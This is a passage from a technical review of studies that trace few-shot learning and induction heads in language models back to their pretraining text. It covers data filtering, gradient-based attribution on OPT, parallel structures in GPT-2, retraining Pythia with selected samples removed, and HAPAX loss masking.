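The number of source documents also determines how accurate a filter has to be. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the relevant documents. If a model would learn to react to a phrase from 2,000 documents, 100 remain, which was too few to produce the reaction in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. If 100 million documents support an ability, 5 million remain, and the model will probably still learn it unless the ability requires an enormous number of examples.

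*Deep Ignorance* includes a test that is closer to few-shot learning. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract. Although they lacked the facts themselves, they could still use those supplied in the prompt, even on the subject that the filter had removed.

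This shows that a model can use information from a prompt about a subject without having trained on documents about that subject. The ability could still come from the training data, because the filtered models trained on more than nine-tenths of the original documents. Stories, manuals, conversations and computer programs all contain later passages that are easier to predict from earlier ones, so removing one subject still leaves many documents from which a model could learn the ability.

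A researcher could instead define the class by structure, for example as every document in which an earlier passage helps predict a later one. But this describes most coherent text, so removing it would leave the model almost nothing to learn language from. If the retrained model then failed at few-shot learning, the cause could be its poor grasp of language. Comparing it with a model retrained after removing the same number of documents at random wouldn't help much, since both would have too little data.

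Researchers can also make smaller interventions, such as deleting explicit sums to study arithmetic. Or they can keep a document and withhold the training signal from selected tokens, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine. To study few-shot learning, they would select tokens that the model can predict by looking back at similar text, including the repetitions that seem to favour induction heads. The model would still train on the rest of each document, so it could learn ordinary language with much less practice at using its context.

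## Searching pretraining text for the source of few-shot learning: OPT and GPT-2

Before 2025, two groups of researchers searched real pretraining text for the source of few-shot learning. Han, Simig and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data*, looked for individual texts that make a model better at using the examples in its prompt. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, looked for a relation between phrases that occurs throughout ordinary text. Both groups took pretrained models that could already learn from a prompt and trained them a little further on selected or altered text.

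### Texts that act like few-shot prompts

Han and colleagues studied OPT-6.7B, a Meta model with 6.7 billion weights. They found 17 classification tasks on which examples in the prompt raised the model's performance by at least 10%, and chose six of them. These were judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and of tweets (Sentiment140), sorting news by topic (AG News), judging whether a story is coherent (Story Cloze), detecting spam messages (SMS Spam) and checking answers to questions about tweets (TweetQA).

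The method, ORCA-ICL, computes the gradient of the model's loss on the correct answers to 500 few-shot prompts from one task. It then computes the gradient of the ordinary training loss on each pretraining text and measures the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. A training step on a text with high similarity should also lower the loss on the prompts. Unlike an influence function, this score does not account for the curvature of the loss.

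The search takes up to five rounds. The method first selects the 400 texts with the highest similarity and trains the original model on them. It then recomputes the prompts' gradient using the new weights, selects 400 more texts, and trains the original model again on all the texts selected so far. Later rounds therefore search for what the earlier texts didn't supply. Five rounds yield 2,000 texts, enough for 125 weight updates.

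The search took about a week per task on 32 GPUs, although it covered only 2.5 million texts of 2,048 tokens each, about 3% of OPT's corpus. To save time, the researchers computed one gradient for each group of four texts, so a text could be selected because of the other three in its group.

### Gains on four tasks out of six

The table compares accuracy after training on the selected texts with accuracy after training on the same number of random texts, averaged over five random draws. The last two columns give accuracy with no examples in the prompt, before and after training on the selected texts.

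| Task | Selected texts | Random texts (± standard deviation) | No examples, before | No examples, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS Spam | 64.7 | 46.6 ± 4.2 | 44.4 | 43.8 |
| SST-2 | 83.2 | 75.9 ± 1.6 | 46.8 | 46.8 |
| Story Cloze | 67.5 | 65.3 ± 1.5 | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| AG News | 75.4 | 73.8 ± 0.4 | 46.1 | 44.1 |
| Sentiment140 | 66.7 | 66.0 ± 1.4 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| TweetQA | 61.3 | 61.3 ± 0.8 | 50.4 | 50.3 |

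The selected texts beat the random ones by more than one standard deviation on four tasks, with a gain of 18 percentage points on spam. They made no clear difference on Sentiment140 and TweetQA, where accuracy was slightly below the original model's 67.2% and 62.4%. Han and colleagues suspected that TweetQA is harder because its examples contain facts that don't carry over to the next question.

A gain of one standard deviation could easily arise by chance here, because the researchers reported the result for whichever number of rounds worked best. The highest of five independent random results is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. The five rounds share texts, so the advantage from picking the best one is probably smaller, but the gain on Story Cloze (1.5 standard deviations) is still weak evidence. The other three gains are about four standard deviations or more.

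The gain on spam is large but odd, because the examples had hardly helped the original model. It scored 45.1% with them and 44.4% without. In such a case, a small change in how readily the model answers "spam" could raise accuracy a lot, which might account for part of the gain.

Texts selected for one task should help with the others if they support a general ability to learn from prompts, but they did so only sometimes. Texts selected for news topics raised accuracy on spam to 59.2%, nearly 13 points above random texts. But texts selected for spam did worse than random ones on SST-2, AG News and Sentiment140, by more than one standard deviation on each. Han and colleagues concluded that part of the few-shot behaviour is specific to the task.

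The test without examples was a control. If the texts had only taught the model about films or spam, accuracy might have risen on this test too, and on most tasks it didn't. This is useful evidence, but the control is not very sensitive. Without examples, the model was close to 50% on most of the two-way tasks, perhaps because the prompt didn't make clear which labels the user wanted. If so, better knowledge of the subject might not raise accuracy until the prompt made the labels clear.

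### What the selected texts had in common

Han and colleagues then asked what distinguished the selected texts from random ones. They began with topic, which should matter if the model recognises tasks from its training, but not if it follows a general procedure. Using MAUVE, a measure of how similar two collections of texts are, they compared the selected and random texts with each task's data. For five tasks, they found no significant difference in similarity. For film reviews, the selected texts were less similar to the task than the random ones. One text selected for spam detection was a news article about a Samsung virtual-reality headset.

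Rare tokens also made up more of the selected texts. In most texts, a token's frequency falls roughly as a power of its rank, and that power is called the Zipf coefficient. The tenth most common token appears a tenth as often as the most common one if the coefficient is 1, and about a sixth as often if it is 0.8, so a lower coefficient means that uncommon tokens make up more of the text. The average coefficient was significantly lower in the selected texts for all six tasks.

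The third comparison measured how much distant context helps to predict a token:

information gain = log p(token | long context) − log p(token | short context).

If a token has a probability of 0.1 given the short context and 0.2 given the long one, the gain is log 2, or about 0.69. Han and colleagues kept the short context at an average of 128 tokens and increased the long one from 256 to 1,024. They measured the gain with a smaller OPT model so that the measurement wouldn't depend on the model they were explaining. The gain was lower in the selected texts than in random ones, and the gap widened as the long context grew.

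This is surprising, since few-shot learning depends on using earlier context. Han and colleagues proposed that the selected texts contain distracting passages, so a model has to learn which parts of the context are relevant. That would be good practice for a prompt with examples from several classes. But distant context can also be unhelpful because it is unrelated to what follows, and the measure doesn't separate the two cases. The researchers described their analysis of these features as correlational and suggested testing the relationship by building training data with more rare tokens or harder context.

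### Phrases that follow the same template

Chen and colleagues began by observing that ordinary text rarely looks like a few-shot prompt but often contains phrases built in similar ways. Their example was a medical abstract that mentions estimating "mortality rates again in 2015" and later reports "infant mortality in 2013". The two phrases are like two examples of the same small task, supplying a year after a certain kind of wording.

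The researchers split each phrase into its last token, x, and the text before it, c. A parallel structure is a pair of phrases in the same context window (the stretch of text a model processes at once) that come from the same distribution of phrases. Two phrases are too few to test directly whether they share a distribution, so the researchers relied on the fact that training on one example of a task usually helps with another.

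The test takes a trained model with weights w and makes one gradient step on the earlier phrase:

w′ = w + η ∇log p(x₁ | c₁; w),

where η is the size of the step. The strength of the pair is the resulting improvement on the later phrase:

α = log p(x₂ | c₂; w′) − log p(x₂ | c₂; w).

If the step raises the probability of "2013" from 0.02 to 0.03, α is log 1.5, or about 0.41. For a small step, α is approximately a gradient dot product, as with the tail-patch. Both studies therefore relied on similar gradients, but Han and colleagues compared texts to few-shot prompts, while Chen and colleagues compared phrases within one text. Chen and colleagues' detector never used a few-shot task, so any effect on few-shot learning couldn't come from selecting text to match the tasks.

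Testing every pair separately would take too long. In a window of 1,024 tokens, the researchers grouped the earlier phrases into batches of 128 and made one step per batch, reducing about a thousand steps to eight. They also limited the context of each later phrase to between 6 and 12 tokens. The approximate strengths correlated at 0.71 with the exact ones. This shortcut identifies the later phrase but only the general region of its earlier partner.

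The detected pairs included exact repetitions, matching punctuation, similar grammar and examples that require knowledge, such as basketball players followed by their positions. The two phrases in a pair were 343 tokens apart on average, about a third of the window.

### Replacing one token in each pair

To measure the effect of these pairs, Chen and colleagues replaced the last token of each selected later phrase with a random token from the vocabulary, at rates from 5% to 20%. They then continued training GPT-2 models on the altered text, which came from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training corpus. For comparison, they trained some copies on clean text and others on text with the same number of random replacements in arbitrary places.

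The few-shot tests consisted of four language tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb, and five symbolic ones, such as copying a sequence or recognising a palindrome. Prompts contained 64 to 128 examples. Scores are percentage points above random guessing, so 0 means the model learned nothing useful from the examples.

Averaged over four model sizes, replacing parallel structures lowered few-shot accuracy by 51% relative to clean text, while adding noise in arbitrary places lowered it by about 2%. The table shows the average across the nine tasks for each model size. Its last column covers tokens that are easier to predict from distant context but don't belong to a parallel structure.

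| GPT-2 model | Clean text | Parallel structures replaced | Other long-range dependencies replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (117 million weights) | 17.3 | 5.1 | 12.3 |
| Medium (345 million) | 34.8 | 16.7 | 28.1 |
| Large (744 million) | 38.6 | 24.3 | 37.6 |
| XL (1.6 billion) | 38.7 | 24.0 | 37.6 |

The fall is between 12 and 18 percentage points at every model size. In relative terms, it shrinks from 71% in the smallest model to 37% and 38% in the two largest, mostly because the larger models started with higher scores. Noise in arbitrary places didn't lower the average in the three larger models, and it raised the average by 4.0 points in the Large model and 2.5 in the XL. These scores can therefore move by several points, but not by as many as 14, for reasons unrelated to parallel structures.

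A low few-shot score can mean that a model can't work out the task from the prompt or that it can't do the task. To separate the two, the researchers fine-tuned the altered models on 128 examples of each task. Models trained without intact parallel structures then scored within half a percentage point of those trained with arbitrary noise at every size. The damage was therefore largely confined to learning from the prompt.

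### Repetition and long-range dependency

Exact repetition is the simplest parallel structure, and induction heads use it. To test whether it explained the whole result, Chen and colleagues ran a version of the experiment that left intact any pair ending in the same two tokens. Few-shot accuracy still fell by 38%, so other patterns must matter too. Accuracy on the copying task fell by 82%, even though the text still contained its exact repetitions. The researchers concluded that models generalise from one kind of parallel structure to another.

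Replacing other tokens that depend on distant context lowered accuracy by 17.5% on average, and nearly all of this drop came from the two smaller models in the table. This comparison makes it unlikely that parallel structures matter only because they make a model use distant context.

Chen and colleagues' result is compatible, despite an apparent conflict, with Han and colleagues' finding that supportive texts gain less than usual from distant context, because Han and colleagues averaged over every token in a text, while Chen and colleagues picked out individual tokens. The headset article repeats "VR", "Odyssey" and "AMOLED", and a few such tokens could be easy to predict from earlier text even if most of the article is not. The studies also tested different effects of the text. A finished model may have little left to learn from easy patterns and more to learn from hard ones, even if it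 first acquired the ability from the easy ones.

### What continued training can show about origins

Han and colleagues chose tasks that OPT could already learn from prompts. OPT had also very likely trained on the selected texts already, because they came from its own corpus. The experiment shows that training on these texts again, at the end, strengthens an existing ability. Matlin and colleagues point out that giving a text more weight and removing it are different interventions, and that estimating the effect of one doesn't establish the effect of the other. Han and colleagues acknowledged that other texts might have been supportive for earlier versions of the model, and that their method would miss these.

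Later work suggests that this can easily happen. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to learn the features of various plants and animals. Training on the dog helped the network with the sparrow while it was learning to tell animals from plants, but made the sparrow harder later, when it was separating mammals from birds. They also estimated how much tokens that continue a repeated sequence influenced each other in Pythia models. This influence began to grow after about 128 training steps, seemed to peak around step 30,000 and then fell, so a score computed only at the end of training would understate it.

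Chen and colleagues damaged few-shot learning instead of strengthening it, which is closer to a test of necessity. But they too changed a model that already had the ability. They would have preferred to train from scratch but lacked the computing power. They used random tokens because leaving the selected tokens out of the loss would have let GPT-2 keep what it had already learned. Their experiment therefore measured how well a model can unlearn few-shot learning.

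Random tokens can also teach a model to expect patterns to break. Suppose 100 passages set up a pattern, and 90 complete it as expected and 10 don't. The detector selects phrases that the earlier text helps to predict, so it mostly selects from the 90. If it selects 85 of them, the altered text has 5 expected endings, 10 other endings and 85 random tokens. A model trained on this text learns that such patterns usually fail, whereas a model that never saw the 100 passages would learn nothing about them. The control doesn't correct for this, because noise in arbitrary places affects expected and unexpected endings alike.

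The 82% fall in copying fits this explanation at least as well as the one Chen and colleagues gave. A model that has learned not to rely on patterns in general would also stop copying, even if exact repetitions remained in its training text. The fine-tuning test can't distinguish between the two explanations, because a model that ignores its prompt can still learn a task through weight updates.

Researchers could test this by briefly training the damaged models on clean text, much as O'Brien and colleagues used further training to tell suppressed knowledge from missing knowledge. If few-shot learning returned within a few hundred steps, the noise had probably suppressed it rather than erased it. But this test would show only how the finished model stores the ability. To learn where it came from, researchers have to change the text while the ability is forming, as a later study of Pythia did,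 or from the start of training. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) intervened from the start of training, leaving copyable tokens in the text but excluding them from the loss.

### Whole corpora compared from scratch

An earlier study had also trained models from scratch, but with much coarser changes to the data. *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2022) trained versions of HyperCLOVA, a Korean model similar to GPT-3, on different parts of its corpus. Most had 1.3 billion weights. In one few-shot test, KorQuAD, the model received a passage and four answered questions, then had to answer a fifth. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

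| Training text | Tokens available (billions) | KorQuAD exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer site | 27.0 | 4.9 |
| Encyclopedias | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Both of these | 28.7 | 42.1 |
| Online communities | 82.5 | 3.1 |
| News | 73.1 | 0.1 |
| Online communities and news | 150 | 9.0 |
| Full corpus | 150 | 56.2 |

Adding a small amount of encyclopedia text to the text from the question-and-answer site raised the score from 4.9% to 42.1%, far more than the sum of the scores for each source alone. The two sources interact strongly, so Lewontin's objection applies to dividing the credit between them. Part of the interaction may simply reflect overfitting, because the encyclopedia text was so small that the model overfitted when trained on it alone.

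Training on text that matched a task's topic didn't guarantee success at the task. The model trained on the encyclopedia corpus didn't do well on KorQuAD, even though that corpus contains Korean Wikipedia, the source of KorQuAD's passages. A model trained only on news did badly at sorting headlines by topic from examples. This agrees with what Han and colleagues found for single texts. The comparison between corpora is better evidence about where few-shot learning comes from than either continued-training study, because these models started with no few-shot ability. But corpora of 27 billion tokens differ in many ways, and the comparison doesn't show which differences matter.

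### A list of texts or a relation between phrases

Han and colleagues identified up to 2,000 texts for each task as a source of few-shot learning. They searched about one thirty-sixth of the corpus, so if that part was typical, the whole corpus contains some 70,000 texts that would score as highly for each task. The experiment gives no reason to think that the model needed any particular one of them. The features these texts share, rare tokens and unhelpful distant context, are also too common in all sorts of writing to define a class of texts that one could remove.

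Parallel structures are easier to look for in another corpus, because the one-step test works on any text, although it requires a trained model. They are also a narrower target than coherent text as a whole, which would be too much to remove. But finding them doesn't identify a list of documents. At the lowest rate, Chen and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens, or about 50 in a typical window of 1,024, and recipes, football reports and contracts can all contain parallel phrases.

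In a corpus of a billion tokens, 5% is 50 million phrases. If they were spread evenly, deleting a document of 1,024 tokens would remove only about one millionth of them. The phrases are also at least partly interchangeable if practice on one kind of pattern helps with others, as Chen and colleagues believed. A document's leave-one-out effect on few-shot learning should then be close to zero, even if the relation is essential to it.

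Some documents may still contain many more of these phrases than others, which could be why gradient methods rank them highly. The headset article, which repeats names, may be one of them. Chen and colleagues said it was unclear how the rare tokens in Han and colleagues' texts relate to parallel structures. Counting the parallel structures in those texts and in random ones would be a simple test. If the selected texts contained more, their scores would partly measure how often they use parallel structures, and another document with as many should do equally well.

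## Retraining Pythia without the documents that score highest for induction heads

The experiments on OPT and GPT-2 changed the training text of models that could already learn from their prompts. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, instead changed Pythia's text early in training, when part of this ability first develops. They scored at least 800,000 training samples per model for their effect on one induction head, a small mechanism that copies patterns from earlier in a text, rather than on few-shot learning itself. They then retrained the models with the highest-scoring samples deleted or duplicated.

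### How an induction head copies

An attention head assigns a weight to the current token and to each earlier one. The weights add up to 1, and the head passes on information from each token in proportion to its weight.

Suppose a text so far reads "K F Q T K". F came after K the first time, so F is a reasonable prediction for the next token. An induction head makes this prediction using information from a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds to each position a record of the token before it. The record at F's position is therefore K. At the second K, the induction head finds the position with that record and raises the probability of F.

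Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that this rule works for any two tokens, even if the pair never appeared in training. The model needs at least two layers, and their one-layer models never developed induction heads. The rule can also make predictions worse. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and models became worse at predicting "Potter" after the heads formed.

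The prefix-matching score measures how well a head does this on a repeated sequence of random tokens, such as "K F Q T K F Q T". The head should attend from the second K to the first F, from the second F to the first Q, and from the second Q to the first T. If it gives these positions attention weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, its score is their average, 0.8. Because the tokens are random, knowledge of language doesn't help. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) found that only about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or higher, though some reach 0.98.

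### A broader measure of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues used "in-context learning" to mean any improvement in prediction as a text goes on, which is broader than few-shot learning. Their in-context learning score is the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. If the average loss is 2.6 on the 500th token and 3.0 on the 50th, the score is −0.4, so the model gives the later token about 1.5 times as much probability as the earlier one.

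In their models, this gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads formed during the same period. When they removed these heads from small models without feed-forward layers, almost all of the in-context learning disappeared. For large models they had only correlational evidence, and they warned that some other change at the same time might cause both the heads and the improvement.

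The score is an indirect measure of few-shot learning. A model can predict the 500th token better than earlier ones because it has picked up the names, subject and style of the text, even if it can't learn a task from examples. The gap also stayed at about 0.4 across many model sizes, whereas few-shot accuracy usually rises with size.

### Scoring text by its effect on one head

Mechanistic data attribution uses the influence function but replaces the loss on a test prompt with a probe, f, that measures how well one head does its job. It also restricts the calculation to that head's own weights. The score of a training sample z is

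I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ),

where both gradients and H cover only the head's weights, and EK-FAC approximates H. Since a higher f is better, a positive score means that giving z more weight should strengthen the head.

For induction heads, the probe uses made-up sequences in which a block of random tokens repeats. At each repeated token, it measures how much the head's output raises the logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) of the token that followed the first occurrence. The probe contains no natural text and no few-shot task, so a text can't score highly merely by resembling a test. Chen, Luo and Pan also tried a probe that measured only which tokens the head attends to. The samples selected with that probe had a weaker effect, so it apparently matters that a text also trains the head to copy the token it attends to.

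This approach ignores indirect effects. For example, a text could strengthen the previous-token head, which the induction head depends on, without its score reflecting this. A more basic problem is that these models had completed at most 2,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps, and Lee and colleagues argue that influence functions are especially unstable at such unfinished checkpoints. The scores therefore need support from retraining.

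To save compute, Chen, Luo and Pan scored every sample in a window around the formation of the induction head and none outside it. The window ends when the prefix-matching score, which starts at a noise level of about 0.1, reaches about 0.4 to 0.5. Each sample contains 2,048 tokens, so it may hold several short documents or part of a long one.

| Model (weights) | Steps in window | Samples scored | Samples deleted | Samples duplicated |
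|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 31 million | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| 70 million | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 160 million | 0–799 | 819,200 | 80,000 | 100,000 |

The deleted samples make up just under 10% of those scored at every size. The duplicates come to 12% for the largest model.

### Effects on the heads and on in-context learning

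The researchers kept Pythia's original settings, data order and random seeds. They deleted a sample by discarding its gradient during training. Deleting the highest-scoring samples delayed or weakened the induction head at all four model sizes, while deleting the same number of random samples had a negligible effect. Duplicating the highest-scoring samples made the head form sooner than duplicating random ones. The same experiments on previous-token heads gave similar results.

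The effects were also fairly specific to induction heads. The top samples for one induction head were often top samples for the others too, but their scores for most other heads were about ten times smaller. Deleting or duplicating samples chosen for a single induction head also changed the other induction heads.

In the 14-million-parameter model, no head's prefix-matching score changed by more than about 0.1. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads' scores rose, possibly compensating for it. A drop in one head's score can therefore exaggerate how much copying ability a larger model has lost.

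The in-context learning score, which the researchers measured on Wikipedia articles, changed in the same direction as the induction heads. It got worse when they deleted the top samples and better when they duplicated them. They present this as direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but accept that other factors may contribute.

Retraining Pythia without these documents gives good evidence that they affect both the induction heads and the in-context learning score. It is weaker evidence that the heads cause the higher score, because repetitive text could also train other parts of the model to use distant context. Olsson and colleagues tested that link more directly by removing the heads from a trained model. Neither experiment shows that few-shot learning needs copying, and later experiments that discourage copying suggest that much of it does not.

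### What the top samples look like

Many of the top samples would look like rubbish to a human reader. One is a settings file in the data format XML that lists colours as long, nearly identical strings of characters. Another is a list of university courses that contains the same long web link twice. Others include PHP code, a topology question written in the typesetting language LaTeX, and a string that repeats "Aczg" over and over. One file is full of names like "naqebvq", which is "android" with every letter moved 13 places in the alphabet.

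Such text probably helps because copying is the only good way to predict much of it. If "of the" occurs twice, a model can predict the second "the" without copying, because the phrase is common. General knowledge is little help in predicting a long scrambled name, but a model that can copy can easily predict the name the second time it appears.

Repetition doesn't fully explain the scores. In one control, the researchers added text that had the same repeated two- and three-token sequences as the top samples and matched them in subject area and predictability. The top samples still had a larger effect.

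Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a more precise condition. They generated artificial text and varied two properties separately. Frequency is the share of tokens that have occurred before, and reliability is how often copying what followed the earlier occurrence would give the right answer. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 90%, but not with the two values swapped, although copying would be right for 9% of all tokens in both cases. The heads apparently need repeats that reliably predict the next token. The scrambled names and nearly identical colour codes seem to fit this description.

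### Synthetic text from the same patterns

If the top samples work because of their structure, new text with the same structure should work too. To test this, Chen, Luo and Pan gave the 2,000 highest-scoring samples from the smallest model to DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model. It extracted about 900 templates and wrote programs that generate text from them. The researchers then inserted this text into the training of all four models and measured the head's prefix-matching score at the end of the training interval.

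| Model (weights) | Synthetic samples inserted | Score without them | Score with them | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| 31 million | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| 70 million | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| 160 million | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |

In the largest model, 10,000 samples are only about ten training steps, so extra training can hardly explain the gain. Templates from that model's own top samples raised its score by 2.6%, much less than the templates from the smallest model did.

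This is some of the best evidence for attributing part of a model's ability to a describable kind of text. The generated samples were new, so their effect must come from features they share with the originals. Repeating the templates too often seems to make the samples less useful. In the smallest model, synthetic samples worked better than real high-scoring ones when the researchers added 12,500 or 25,000, but worse at 100,000. The researchers suggest this is because real text is more varied.

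The gains may also be temporary, because the researchers measured them while the heads were still forming or had just formed. In the smallest model, the score took about 800 steps to rise from roughly 0.1 to 0.43. At that average rate, a gain of 0.053 amounts to a lead of about 130 steps.

### When a head forms and whether it forms

Among samples with positive influence scores, the top 10% held up to half of the total influence, or up to about nine times as much per sample as the rest. Yet models trained without high-scoring samples eventually reached head scores similar to those of models trained with duplicates of them. Chen, Luo and Pan therefore call the final formation of the heads a "collective property" of the training data. In the lay summary of *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, they claim to have controlled the "emergence rate" of these mechanisms. This is more accurate than their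 statement elsewhere that the samples were necessary.

Suppose an induction head forms at step 1,500 in one run and at step 2,000 in another that lacks the highest-scoring samples. At step 1,700, only the first model can copy, so the missing samples look essential. By step 143,000, both models copy equally well, so the leave-one-out effect, which is usually defined at the end of training, would be near zero even for the whole group. A score from step 1,700 can therefore be accurate about the speed of learning but misleading about where the finished model's ability came from.

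High-scoring samples also appeared at an even rate throughout the window, as expected from Pythia's shuffled corpus, so a sudden burst of useful text did not cause the sharp rise in the head's score. Samples from different stages were interchangeable as well. When the researchers replaced the top samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with top samples from earlier or later steps, the replacements all worked clearly better than random text.

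Chen, Luo and Pan's explanation is that useful practice builds up steadily until it reaches a threshold, and then the head forms quickly. Text with more reliable repetition supplies more practice per sample, so the head forms sooner. This resembles the earlier example in which any 500 of 1,000 texts are enough, except that here the model keeps training and eventually gets enough practice from other texts.

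In another test, the head's score still rose noticeably when a random 95% of the samples in the window were masked. The remaining 5% contained the usual proportion of repetitive text, so the test shows that a head can start to develop with far less text than the corpus supplies, but not that it could develop without repetition.

Results by Aoyama and colleagues make the masking result less surprising. In their models, the number of training steps before induction heads began to form was about

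574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62),

where B is the number of samples per step and C is the number of tokens per sample. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion weights. Masking 95% of the samples is roughly like reducing B from 1,024 to 51. By this formula, the head would take about three times as many steps to form, not twenty times as many. Deleting a random 10% would delay it by only about 4%, which fits the negligible effect of the random deletions.

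For Pythia's settings, the formula predicts that induction heads begin to form at about step 400, which is plausible for the three larger models in the retraining experiments. In the 14-million-weight model, the main rise came between steps 1,200 and 2,000, so the formula may not hold for very small models.

The evidence suggests that whether induction heads form at all depends on the text as a whole. When Aoyama and colleagues trained on natural text in which only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair of tokens, they found no induction heads. In their artificial text, heads never formed at a reliability of 10%, whatever the frequency. Their natural-text runs ended after 1 billion tokens, so heads might have appeared with more training. Still, a corpus without reliable repetition would probably produce few or no induction heads.

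Removing the highest-scoring 10% of samples leaves much ordinary repetition, such as names, technical terms and quoted phrases, and the induction head still forms, but later. Removing all reliable repetition might instead prevent the head from forming. Nobody has tested this on a natural corpus, and the remaining text would no longer read like normal language.

A delay could still have lasting effects. Lee and colleagues found in their toy network that removing an example did the most damage during the stage when its influence peaked, so a text's timing can matter as well as its content. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether models whose heads form earlier end up with different in-context abilities. When they varied the timing by changing the batch size, the final loss was lowest at an intermediate batch size, and larger batches made the heads form earlier but worsened the loss. This doesn't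 isolate the effect of timing, because batch size affects training in many other ways.

### Single documents and larger models

None of these retrainings tested a document on its own, because each changed 80,000 to 120,000 samples at once. If 100,000 samples share half of the total influence equally, each accounts for 1/200,000 of the total. The windows also cover less than 1% of Pythia's full training run, and the largest retrained model has only 160 million weights. Different random seeds gave similar rankings of the samples, but this doesn't show how much a retrained model would vary from seed to seed.

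The method also requires a known mechanism whose function a probe can measure. An induction head meets this condition, but few-shot learning as a whole has no single agreed mechanism. A follow-up, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), tries to avoid this requirement by first learning a readable set of rules that describes a model's behaviour, then tracing those rules to training data.

Chen, Luo and Pan scored training samples for the OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights but did not retrain either one. The top samples included alphabetical word lists, tables of months and figures, and a list of television episodes that differ only in their numbers. In many of them, a template repeats while some of the words change, so the researchers suggested that induction heads in larger models respond to more abstract repetition. That would make what the heads do more like few-shot learning,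 where the prompt repeats the form of a task with new content. But the suggestion is based on a small number of examples, and without retraining there is no evidence that these texts helped the larger models' heads to form.

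## Few-shot learning when copying is discouraged, and in OLMo-2

The Pythia retraining showed that repetitive text makes induction heads form sooner. These heads copy, but labelling a film review from a few examples may take more than copying. Repetitive text might therefore help models develop few-shot learning as a whole, or only the part that is copying. Researchers have tested this by removing opportunities to copy from a model's training text, adding more of them, and writing prompts on which copying gives the wrong answer.

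### Removing the training signal for copying

Şahin and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion weights from scratch, using Pythia's corpus and settings but changing which tokens counted towards the loss. Their method, HAPAX, leaves a token out of the loss if it and the token before it have already appeared as a pair in the same context window. In "K F Q T K F", the second F is left out because an induction head could predict it from the first "K F". The second K still counts, because K has not followed T before. Every token stays in the model's input.

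The rule excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens. As a control, the researchers trained another model with the same number of positions excluded at random. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model correctly continued 93.7% of repeated random sequences, the randomly masked model 93.5% and the HAPAX model 13.3%. The HAPAX model therefore copied less because of which positions were excluded, not because it had less training signal.

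The HAPAX model still copied a little, but at the end of training its accuracy on this test was 66% below the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 attention heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Six of its ten highest-scoring heads lowered the probability of the right token.

Şahin and colleagues had first tried to suppress the heads directly. When they penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to copy by attending one position further along. When they reset each induction head as it formed, a smaller model ended up with three times as many. Training apparently produces some mechanism for copying as long as copying helps predict the text, so this ability is better explained by the text than by any particular head.

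### Answers that are not in the prompt

The researchers then tested 34 few-shot tasks in which the model must produce an answer rather than pick it out of the question, such as naming a country's capital. Each prompt contained five examples. The ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the HAPAX model 19.5%, so the HAPAX model did almost as well despite having lost most of its ability to copy.

However, some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples by chance. A second version of the test therefore left out all examples containing that answer. The table gives accuracy in both versions.

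| Task group | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer left out | HAPAX, answer left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, such as capitalising a word (8 tasks) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| World knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation of single words (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Whole sentences, such as sentiment (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
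| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The HAPAX model did clearly better on word forms. For example, it gave the right past tense 78.2% of the time, against 55.3% for the ordinary model. With the right answers left out, both models began to improve at about the same point in training. Şahin and colleagues conclude that this kind of few-shot learning can develop without strong copying. Because they trained their models from scratch, their results are better evidence about where few-shot learning comes from than the earlier experiments on finished models. Two more pairs of runs with different seeds, and a pair of models with 2.8 billion weights, showed a similar pattern.

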